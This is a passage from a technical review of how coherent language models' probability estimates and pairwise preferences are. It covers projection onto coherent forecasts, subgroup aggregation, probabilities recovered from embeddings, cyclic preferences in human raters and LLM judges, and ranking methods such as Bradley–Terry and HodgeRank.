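The reasoning makes the biggest difference. Without it, the fine-tuned model is about as accurate as projection, even though it was trained on past outcomes and projection uses none. The last row shows a similar effect for GPT-5.1, which was given the questions, its initial forecasts and the rules, but not its earlier reasoning. Its revised forecasts satisfied every rule but were less accurate than the initial ones. When GPT-5.1 could also read the reasoning, its accuracy improved, but most of the incoherence remained.

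The gain in accuracy doesn't seem to come from resolving contradictions. Removing the inconsistency term made no significant difference to the Brier score (p = 0.70), and neither did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the original one (p = 0.78). The ordinary average of ten runs was not significantly less accurate than the full method (p = 0.21). Each run does its own search and produces its own arguments, so several runs provide more evidence than one, even if they all answer the same question. This probably explains much of the improvement. The related questions and the inconsistency term made the forecasts much more coherent without detectably reducing accuracy.

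These Brier scores cover only the original questions, so projection's guarantee doesn't apply to them, and the comparison leaves out much of projection's improvement. Yuan and colleagues also scored the negated questions, whose outcomes follow from those of the originals. GPT-5.1 did worse on these, with a Brier score of 0.176, and the full method reduced this by 20%, to 0.141. But subtracting its forecasts for the original questions from 1 would have scored 0.152. After projection, the forecasts for a question and its negation add up to 1, so both sets have the same score, 0.147. Over the two sets together, projection therefore improved the Brier score by about 10% and the full method by about 15%.

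The full method reduced the root-mean-square gap between 1 and the summed probabilities of a question and its negation from about 22 percentage points to about 7. A final projection would remove the remaining incoherence and could not increase the total squared error.

The inconsistency term alone wouldn't penalize uninformative answers, such as 0.5 for a question, its negation and every event in a chain. The Brier term prevents such answers to the original questions. Only the distance term directly prevents them for the related questions, but the good score on the negations suggests that it was enough. Hedging doesn't explain the improvement either, since shrinking each forecast towards its group's average improved the Brier score by only 0.88%.

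### Building an estimate from subgroups

A model may also give better answers about parts of a population than about the whole. Suppose it estimates that 50% of adults support a policy, but also that 70% of those under 45 and 40% of those 45 and over do. If the two groups are equally large, the subgroup answers imply 55%. One way to remove the conflict is to discard the direct answer of 50% and keep the 55%.

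Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested whether language models' estimates obey the law of total probability. They split a population in two, split each part again, and so on. They described each subgroup to the model, asked for an estimate, and combined the answers using the subgroups' weights. If the model obeyed the law, every level of splitting would give the same combined estimate. They found widespread violations in the latest models.

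Wolf and colleagues then studied persona prompting, in which the prompt describes the kind of person whose response the model should predict. Totals built from smaller subgroups were often closer to human data than direct estimates for the whole population. They call this the macro fallacy and conclude that models have relevant knowledge about subgroups but don't reliably use it when estimating the total.

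Rebuilding an answer from its parts doesn't always help, and it lowered the text classifier Jev's accuracy by 23 percentage points. Potash's results suggest that the better choice between direct and rebuilt answers depends on the model. He looked separately at the largest conflicts, where the two differed by more than 0.5 in log odds, which is about 12 percentage points near 50%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth in 64% of these cases. For DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answers had smaller errors on average. Each of these models had only 16 to 32 such cases, so a developer would need to test the choice on more questions with known answers.

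DeepSeek's errors in these cases were mainly in the probabilities of the hidden possibilities, such as whether a news source was careful. Someone estimating public opinion can often avoid this problem by taking subgroup sizes from a census.

The total rebuilt from subgroup estimates also depends on how one divides the population. Splitting it by region instead of age might give 52% instead of 55%. If the group sizes are known, each total is a fixed weighted average of the group estimates. The set of coherent estimates is then convex, so projection can reconcile the direct estimate with both sets of subgroup estimates. Agreement alone is still weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that estimated 50% for every subgroup would give the same total under every division. Only a comparison with real people's answers would reveal that its estimates missed the differences between subgroups.

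### Recovering probabilities from a model's internal state

Before a language model answers a question, it converts the question into long lists of numbers called embeddings. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for probabilities in these embeddings instead of relying on the model's answers. They used pairs of questions about dice, such as the chance of rolling a 5 and the chance of rolling anything else.

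The researchers trained a variational autoencoder made of two small neural networks. The encoder compresses each embedding into ten numbers, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the embedding. In a second training step, they reversed the sign of the first number, left the other nine alone, and trained the decoder to produce the embedding of the opposite question. The first number therefore has to capture a difference between the two questions.

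They interpret that number, z, as the log odds of the event:

P = e^z / (1 + e^z).

If z is 2, the probability is 0.88. Reversing the sign gives 0.12, so the two add up to 1. Training uses neither the true probabilities nor the model's stated ones. The results can still be incoherent, because the encoder processes the two questions separately and may not give them exactly opposite values of z.

The table shows the results for Google's Gemma-2-9b on 480 new questions and their complements, which use combinations of dice that were not in the training data.

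| Source of the probabilities | Average gap between 1 and the sum | Correlation with true probabilities | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated separately | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated separately, then normalized | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Stated together, after reasoning | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. With Llama-3.1-8b, the average gap fell from 0.24 to 0.07, while the mean squared error rose from 0.097 to 0.113. Asking Gemma about both events in one prompt and letting it reason was much simpler and gave better results. However, this test doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of seeing both questions.

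Projection under squared distance would also have been more accurate than recovering the probabilities. For an event and its complement, projection reduces the mean squared error by at least a quarter of the average squared gap. Given Gemma's average gap of 0.137, the error would have fallen from 0.093 to 0.088 or less. Normalization does not guarantee a reduction. It turns forecasts of 0.05 and 0, for example, into 1 and 0.

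The complement rule was still useful as a training signal. When Zhu and colleagues removed the sign-reversal step, the average gap on new questions rose to 0.35. They also trained a linear probe on the true probabilities. The probe, which predicts the log odds as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, fitted the training questions almost perfectly, but its correlation with the true probabilities on new dice was −0.13.

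But the rule can't determine which of two complementary events is more likely. Reversing the sign of every z would turn each 0.9 into 0.1 and satisfy the rule equally well. Something like this happened when the researchers used embeddings from earlier layers of Gemma. At layer 25, the average gap was only 0.034, but the correlation with the truth was −0.76. Users therefore have to check the sign against the model's stated answers or a few known probabilities.

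The method partly guards against uninformative answers. If it gave every event a probability of 0.5, z would always be zero and reversing its sign would change nothing, so the decoder could not determine which of the two embeddings to produce. z must therefore carry some information about how the questions differ, but that information need not be about probability.

### When projection provably improves a model

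*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* applies projection to the model itself, so that the correction also covers future answers. The paper uses "coherent" in a narrower sense, for a model that gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent prompts, such as a question and its paraphrase. It proves that projection improves a model under three conditions:

- The ideal model is itself coherent in this sense.
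- The set of models to choose from is closed and convex, which means that it contains every mixture of any two of its members.
- The new model is the coherent member of this set with the smallest average Bregman divergence from the original model.

Under these conditions, the average divergence from the ideal model falls by at least the average divergence between the old and new models. This is the same projection inequality, averaged over prompts instead of summed over events.

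Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording of a question and 0.5 under another, and users choose the two wordings equally often. Projection under squared distance changes both probabilities to 0.7. This lowers the average squared error by 0.04, a quarter of the squared gap between the original probabilities, whatever the correct answer is. As before, the error for one of the wordings may rise.

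The ideal model may not be exactly coherent, because two prompts that look equivalent may differ in meaning. If 0.9 and 0.5 were both correct because one question had a later deadline, projection would introduce errors. The paper shows that projection still helps if the ideal model's departure from coherence is small enough. Under squared distance, it helps if the ideal model's average squared distance from the coherent set is less than a quarter of the average squared distance that projection moves the original model.

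Real neural networks usually violate the convexity condition, because a network of a given size can't reproduce every mixture of two others. Fine-tuning may therefore fail to reach the projected model, and the theorem doesn't cover the model it reaches instead.

Enforcing coherence on only a sample of prompts weakens the guarantee further. In the general case, the paper guarantees an improvement only if the projection diverges from the original model by more than half as much as the ideal model does, plus an allowance for sampling error. A developer can't check this without knowing the ideal model, though stronger assumptions about the divergence give a more direct guarantee.

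Exact projection can make answers less informative. If a model assigns 0.9 to one wording of a question and 0.1 to another, both become 0.5. But this happens only when the original answers cancel out, and the average squared error still falls. Training with a penalty for incoherence doesn't guarantee either of these, because the resulting model need not be the nearest coherent one.

### Training against a bettor

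Dragonevskiy's experiments show what can happen when training includes such a penalty. He presented statements to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in two formats, one in Russian with yes-or-no answers and the other in English with true-or-false answers. A simulated bettor looked for guaranteed profits. The profit on a claim and its negation is half the gap, as before, and the profit on the same claim in two formats is half the difference between the two probabilities. Training minimized

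loss = error on known facts + λ × the bettor's profit,

where λ sets the importance of coherence.

Two of the four runs failed. Some answers settled at 0.5 for everything, while others became extremely confident and consistent with one another but had little connection to the truth. The bettor can't profit from either kind of answer. Average accuracy on new facts was 78.9%, compared with 86.2% for models trained on the facts alone.

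Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term, a Brier score on statements whose truth was known. He also reduced λ from 1 to 0.3 and used a separate set of questions to choose the best version from each run. The table gives the results, averaged over ten runs for each kind of training.

| Training | Profit on a claim and its negation (median) | Profit across formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts |
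|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Known facts | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Known facts and Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 | not reported |
| Known facts, Brier score and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

The third row separates the effect of the bettor from that of the Brier score. Across formats, the Brier score alone did not reduce the profit, so the entire reduction came from the bettor. On negations, the Brier score cut the profit by a factor of 2.4, and the bettor cut it by a further factor of about 80. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from training on known facts, since the difference between 83.2% and 84.8% is smaller than the variation between runs. The bettor made the model much more coherent without a measurable loss of accuracy, though one of the ten runs got substantially worse.

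Dragonevskiy also tried projecting the original model's answers to 412 statements, a repair that needs no training. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims and their negations but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on paraphrases. The drop is consistent with the theorem about squared error, because his projection minimized the largest change in any answer instead of the total squared change, and because accuracy depends only on whether each answer falls on the correct side of 0.5.

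The bettor can learn which bets are sound. In another experiment, a small neural network chose among four bets based on real logical relations and four decoys based on false ones. It learned to put 75% of its stakes on the real ones, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as in the earlier experiment.

The method also worked on a second model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The mean profit on negations fell from 0.221 to 0.076, and accuracy on new facts was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% for training without the bettor. The improvement mostly carried over to a phrasing of negations that the model had not seen in training. But all the test statements came from the same kinds of templates as the training data, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on ordinary text.

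Larger models needed different settings. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one of four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts. Four further runs with either a smaller λ or a larger weight on the Brier score did not collapse, but four runs are too few to establish that the problem is solved.

Even before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model had an almost perfect median coherence score within each question format. Dragonevskiy found that almost all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, although some statements were about invented people and places, where 0.5 would often be sensible. A bettor can't guarantee a profit against someone who is certain that a claim is true and its negation false, even when nobody could know whether the claim is true. Another model, SmolLM3-3B, was much more confident about real facts than about invented ones, but its coherence score was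 worse.

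## Cyclic preferences in human raters, language-model judges and reward models

A reward model can't have cyclic preferences, because it gives each response a single score. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A also scores higher than C. This is true even if the scores are a bad measure of quality, such as a count of the commas in each response.

Human raters and many LLM judges compare responses in pairs, so their judgments can contain cycles, and so can the data used to train a reward model. A pairwise preference model can represent these cycles, but a reward model hides the conflict without resolving it, as when the Bradley–Terry model gave three items in a cycle equal scores.

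An LLM judge that grades responses one at a time can't have cyclic preferences if it grades each response once and the developer reuses that grade in every comparison. If it grades both responses afresh for each comparison, random variation in the grades can produce a cycle.

### Ways of counting cycles

A judge who decides every comparison by flipping a coin makes 25% of triples cyclic on average, because the three comparisons in a triple have eight equally likely outcomes and two of them are cycles.

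When there are many items, no judge can produce a much larger share of cyclic triples than random choice, which makes 25% of triples cyclic on average. Every transitive triple has exactly one item that beats the other two, and an item with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Summing this over all items gives the number of transitive triples, which is smallest when all items win about equally often. With 20 items, at least 810 of the 1,140 triples must be transitive, so at most 29% can be cyclic.

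The percentage also depends on whether one counts cyclic triples or complete sets of votes that contain a cycle. With five items, coin flips still make 25% of triples cyclic on average, but 88% of complete sets of ten votes contain at least one cycle. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give an example with 102 items, numbered from 0 to 101, in which someone prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If the exception is that they prefer 0 to 2, there is one cyclic triple, but if they instead prefer 0 to 101, there are 100, one for each number in between. In either case, reversing that one vote would make the preferences transitive.

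Even those 100 cycles are only 0.06% of the 171,700 triples, but each of the 102 items is in at least one cycle. Researchers could accurately report the same preferences as 0.06% cyclic if they counted triples or 100% cyclic if they counted items. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted the same thing.

### Noise and genuine cycles in human choices

The best-known evidence that individual people have cyclic preferences comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. He selected eight of 18 volunteers who had seemed prone to cycles in a preliminary test. Each compared every pair of gambles 20 times, with other choices in between to make it harder to remember earlier answers. Tversky treated a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose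 it more than half the time. He found cycles in these majority choices.

Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found that only one of the violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences are transitive on every occasion.

In their example, a student offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places: an alumni center (A), a library (B) and a coffee shop (C). She always picks the one closer to where she teaches that day. On Mondays she teaches next to A, and her order of preference is A, B, C. On Wednesdays it is B, C, A, and on Fridays it is C, A, B. Over the term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

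Changing preferences can't explain every pattern of choices, though. On any day when someone ranks A above B and B above C, they must also rank A above C. This leads to the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Suppose another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices are transitive, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. No mixture of rankings could produce these rates, because any mixture with the first two rates would rank A above C at least 80% of the time.

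This is the coherence test for probabilities, with rankings as the possible outcomes and statements such as "A ranks above B" as the events. The triangle inequalities are a sufficient test for up to five items, but longer lists require additional inequalities.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight participants had choice rates outside the coherent set, but only one was significantly outside. They repeated the experiment with 18 students not selected for cyclic choices, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two were significantly outside the coherent set, both from the same student. At the 5% level, one would expect two or three by chance.

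Counting cyclic triples would have given a misleading impression of these students. The two sets of choices that differed significantly from a mixture of rankings had 29 and 46 cyclic triples. Twelve other sets had more than 29 but did not differ significantly from such a mixture, and six of those twelve fitted one perfectly.

Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. The adviser's choice rates would have been the same if she had preferred A to B, B to C and C to A on two-thirds of days, and the reverse on the other third. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of cyclic preferences might also fit their data, but they favour the simpler explanation.

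*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) tries to use response times to distinguish cyclic preferences from errors in choice. Choice rates alone can mislead because a person's errors may favour one option. Someone who slightly prefers B might still choose A 55% of the time if errors in favour of A are more common. People usually choose faster when their preference is stronger, so response times provide separate evidence of what they prefer. For some pairs, choices and response times together establish which option a person prefers, whatever the pattern of errors.

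Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this method to two existing datasets of repeated choices between lotteries. Among the chains of options for which the method could determine the preferences, 19% in one dataset and 14% in the other showed genuinely cyclic preferences. They say that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cases, even if the preferences change over time. The percentages cover only chains the method could determine, so they are not rates for all choices.

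The most common cycles resemble the professor's. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which brought them back to the first lottery. The method depends on the link between speed and strength of preference, which might not hold for someone who used a quick rule of thumb for some pairs and thought carefully about others.

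These experiments used gambles, so they don't establish how often raters have cyclic preferences about chatbot responses. But training data can contain cycles even if no rater has cyclic preferences. If one rater ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785. A developer who finds a cycle in pooled votes therefore can't infer that any rater was inconsistent.

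### Cycles in the verdicts of LLM judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, each judge compared the responses of three models, two at a time. The researchers showed each pair twice in each order and averaged the probabilities that the judge gave to its verdicts. They treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

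The table gives the percentage of instructions on which the verdicts were not transitive, first with this rule for ties and then without it.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
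| Best two close, third far behind | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All close | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

The figures with ties include intransitive verdicts that aren't cycles, such as when the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. A judge that picked win, loss or tie at random for each of the three comparisons would score 52%, because 14 of the 27 possible patterns are intransitive. These figures should therefore be compared with 52% rather than the 25% rate for coin flips.

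Without the rule for ties, nearly all the violations are strict cycles, so 25% is the right comparison. Both judges had violation rates under 3%. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much worse than GPT-4-Turbo when ties are included, but about as good when they are not.

The main reason for this difference is position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that always prefers the first response it sees gives A a probability of 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to 0.5 and counts as a tie. For more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict on at least one of the three pairs changed with the order, so many of its averages were close to 0.5. A small difference could turn one tie into a win and break transitivity.

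Low cycle rates are weak evidence that a judge is good, because a judge that always preferred the longer response would have no cycles. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo had few strict cycles because other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, decided its verdicts once the position bias had cancelled out.

Position also mattered for GPT-4-Turbo. When all three models were close in quality, it gave the same verdicts in both orders on all three pairs for 217 instructions, and only one of these had a transitivity violation. Among the other 588 there were 67 violations (11%). This comparison can't establish how many violations position bias caused, because order probably has the most influence when two responses are almost equally good, and such responses may also be harder to rank consistently for other reasons. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't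 the only cause, because a few violations remain when the order makes no difference, but for this group of models that conclusion rests on a single instruction.

Showing each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing the order at random. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict increased the number of instructions on which the order made no difference from 217 to 301, but it also increased violations of transitivity from 68 to 153 and strict cycles from 23 to 47.

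Most of these conflicts disappeared when the researchers averaged the verdicts over all the instructions. Among 20 models, no three formed a cycle on average. When the researchers instead used one verdict per pair, with the order chosen at random, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen.

Even without cycles, the average win rates didn't quite fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o beat each other equally often, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the actual figure was 72%. Small departures like this can change the rankings in benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models against each possible opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same position in every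 ranking.

### Testing for a single noisy scale

Choices from a single scale can form cycles by chance, so cycles alone aren't enough to reject the scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) used a test based on strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, this condition requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time. If A beats C only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points, even though the majority choices are transitive.

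They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, or which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The researchers used four wordings of each question and both orders. The test has four steps:

1. Order the items by their average win rate against all the others.
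2. For every three items, taken in that order, calculate the shortfall, counting it as zero if there is none. Average the results.
3. Estimate what a single scale would predict. The chance that one item beats another may rise with the gap between their average win rates in any way, so the test doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. Simulate 1,000 datasets from these predictions, with as many choices per pair as in the real data, and count how often the average shortfall is at least as large as the real one.

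For nearly every combination of model and task, the test rejected the hypothesis that a single noisy scale explains the choices. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The shortfalls remained significant when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately, so mixing prompts doesn't explain the result.

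The size of the effect varied greatly. For OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car dilemmas, the average shortfall was typically 9.2 percentage points larger than a single scale would predict. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was only 0.02 points larger. With so many choices, the test can detect departures from a single scale that would hardly affect a ranking.

A significant result doesn't prove that the model has cyclic preferences or several rankings of the items, because the test assumes that the noise is equally large for every item. Suppose a model's population estimates for cities A and B barely vary, so it always chooses A as the larger, but its estimate for city C varies widely. It might choose B over C 60% of the time and A over C 62% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to choose A over C every time, and the 38-point shortfall comes entirely from the variation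 in its estimate for C.

Something similar may explain part of the results on factual questions. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, 13.8% of triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all city triples. City populations have a correct order, so these inconsistencies must involve mistakes. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the inconsistencies on moral questions come from several conflicting rankings within the model, each transitive on its own.

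### Rankings of moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports results that count against that explanation. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. Each question described violations of two of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, and asked which was morally worse, which made 21 possible pairs. The researchers used six sets of examples, from the most to the least severe, and presented each set in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

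They didn't have to estimate choice rates from repeated answers. They read the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as its next word, which give the rate directly. They then applied three tests to each set of choices:

| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with the more probable choice on every pair | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| The same, with a probability of at least 0.9 for every choice | 8 of 60 (13%) |
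| Some mixture of rankings fits all the probabilities | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The last test is the one Regenwetter and colleagues applied to people, extended to seven items. If the language models were drawing on several transitive rankings, most sets should have passed it. The kind of random error Chawla and colleagues allow for doesn't explain the failures, because their model of several rankings can only produce choice rates that pass this test. But the two studies used different language models and different questions, so their results don't fully conflict.

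Forty percent of the sets failed even the first test, but the models' choices were still far more structured than random ones. Flipping a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a transitive set only 0.24% of the time.

In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two examples in each question changed the ranking or the triples that violated transitivity. In one set, Grok rated physical harm the worst violation in the original order and the second least serious after the reversal.

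Averaging made the models look much more consistent. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models passed both the first test and the mixture test, with nearly the same ranking. Gemini passed the mixture test after averaging, although none of its 12 sets had passed. This is possible because the coherent set is convex, so points outside it on different sides can have an average inside it. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match that of any of the 12 sets.

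Wasson and colleagues regard the average ranking as an artifact. That seems too strong for averaging over the two orders, which removes position bias and may reveal a preference that the bias had obscured. Averaging over different examples is harder to defend, because a model could reasonably judge one case of disloyalty to be worse than one case of unfairness and judge the opposite for another pair. The study doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of averaging.

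### When the order is transitive but the amounts conflict

Judgments can rank items transitively and still be incoherent about how much better one item is than another. Suppose a model estimates that A is worth 10 dollars more than B, B 10 dollars more than C, and A 50 dollars more than C. The ranking is transitive, but no set of prices fits all three estimates.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for conflicts of this kind. Each model received a description of a person's preferences and answered two types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, it estimated the highest price the person would pay for an item. In the second, it was given two offers with their prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

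The answers should agree. If a flight is worth 400 dollars to someone and costs 300, buying it leaves them 100 dollars better off. If another flight is worth 450 dollars and costs 320, buying it leaves them 130 dollars better off, so its price could rise by 30 dollars before they became indifferent between the two. If the model answers 10 dollars when asked directly how much the price could rise, its answers conflict by 20 dollars.

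Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times, averaged the answers, and compared the two types of question. They also compared direct answers about two offers with the sum of the answers linking those offers through a third.

| Model | Conflicts between the two types of question | Cases in which the preferred offer changed | Conflicts between direct answers and chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% |
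| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

The table counts only statistically significant conflicts and changes, which random variation can't easily explain, though some may be small in dollars. The order of preference was much more stable than the dollar amounts. Most conflicts between the two types of question involved no significant reversal of the preferred offer.

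Ford and colleagues also found the item values that best fit all the answers. This is another projection under squared distance, with item values in place of outcome probabilities. The remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. They warn against comparing these categories directly, because the hotel questions had a different structure.

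People's answers about prices also depend on how they are asked. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't establish whether language models are worse than people, or which type of question better reflects what the person wants. The conflicts still matter for software that turns a model's answers into a single numerical score. The Bradley–Terry formula, for example, depends on the difference between two scores, so the size of that difference must be right as well as the order.

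### Coherence and model size

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), by contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' preferences were stable and transitive, and that larger and more capable models were more coherent. They asked models to choose between pairs of statements, then fitted a score for each statement, with random noise around it.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting scores to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. They took statements from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. An invented example is a ladder that runs from slight relief from an illness to a complete cure. Human reviewers marked some versions for revision and GPT-5.5 checked the order, which left 100 ladders.

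Each model then compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model should choose a better version over any given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that statement. If a model prefers version 5 to version 4 when it sees them together, version 4 to some other statement, and that statement to version 5, its preferences form a cycle.

On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the series of seven win rates never fell. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Their comparisons of those versions with something else did not consistently reflect this preference.

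The 59.5% figure makes the models look more incoherent than they are. A whole series fails if the win rate drops once by one choice in 20, such as from 50% to 45%. Each series has six steps, so if steps failed independently, a 59.5% pass rate would mean that about 92% of them went in the right direction. Curves that were never allowed to fall explained 93% of the variation in the win rates on average.

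A model can also score well on this measure by ignoring the differences between versions. If all seven versions lose every comparison, the win rate is zero throughout and the series passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58% of its series had a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration. GLM-4.5 Base, which had only its initial training on text, had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, although 87.4% of its series had a significant trend. The researchers calculated its win rates from word probabilities, which rarely tie exactly, so tiny drops probably caused many of its failures.

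For these reasons, Ajavi and colleagues have a stronger case against perfect coherence than against the broad order that Mazeika and colleagues found. Ajavi and colleagues' results do cast doubt on the claim that coherence grows with model size. The table gives the pass rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
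| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning. Reasoning made a large difference within the GPT-5.4 family, but it raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate by only about 4 percentage points and lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. With reasoning, the average pass rate was 89% for statements about life and species but only 39% for statements about personal freedom.

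The shortfalls that Chawla and colleagues measured somewhat better support the claim about size. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest of their seven models, had the largest shortfalls on jokes, city populations and the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B had smaller shortfalls than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks, though it is also a newer model. But Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest model by total size, was almost perfectly consistent on city populations and among the least consistent on the car dilemmas. Factual knowledge could explain the improvement on cities, since a model that has learned two cities' populations is unlikely to change its answer. It wouldn't help with moral dilemmas, which have no agreed order to learn.

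## Turning cyclic comparisons into one ranking

A developer who has to publish a leaderboard needs a ranking even when the comparisons contain a cycle. One main method fits scores to all the comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry model does. The other looks for the set of comparisons with the smallest total weight that can be deleted or reversed so that no cycle remains.

Suppose a judge compares three responses many times. A beats B 88% of the time (log-odds of 2), B beats C 73% of the time (log-odds of 1), and C beats A 65% of the time (log-odds of 0.6). Both methods rank A first but disagree about the order of B and C.

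### Fitting scores to every comparison

To fit a Bradley–Terry model, a computer looks for the scores r that maximize

Σ nᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j),

where P(i beats j) is the win probability that the scores imply and nᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. This takes little time even for hundreds of items. If every pair has met equally often, the ranking follows the number of wins. Over one match against each opponent, A wins 1.24 times on average, C 0.91 times and B 0.85 times, so the ranking is A, C, B.

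Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, proposed a least-squares alternative, now called HodgeRank. Let Yᵢⱼ be the margin by which i beats j, here in log-odds, and wᵢⱼ the number of comparisons behind it. HodgeRank chooses the scores s that

minimize Σ wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ − Yᵢⱼ)², summed over all compared pairs.

This is an ordinary linear regression. When the data cover every pair equally, each item's score is its total margin divided by the number of items. A's score is (2 − 0.6)/3 = 0.47, B's is (−2 + 1)/3 = −0.33, and C's is (−1 + 0.6)/3 = −0.13, so the ranking is again A, C, B.

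| Comparison | Judge's margin | Difference between the scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B over C | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| C over A | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

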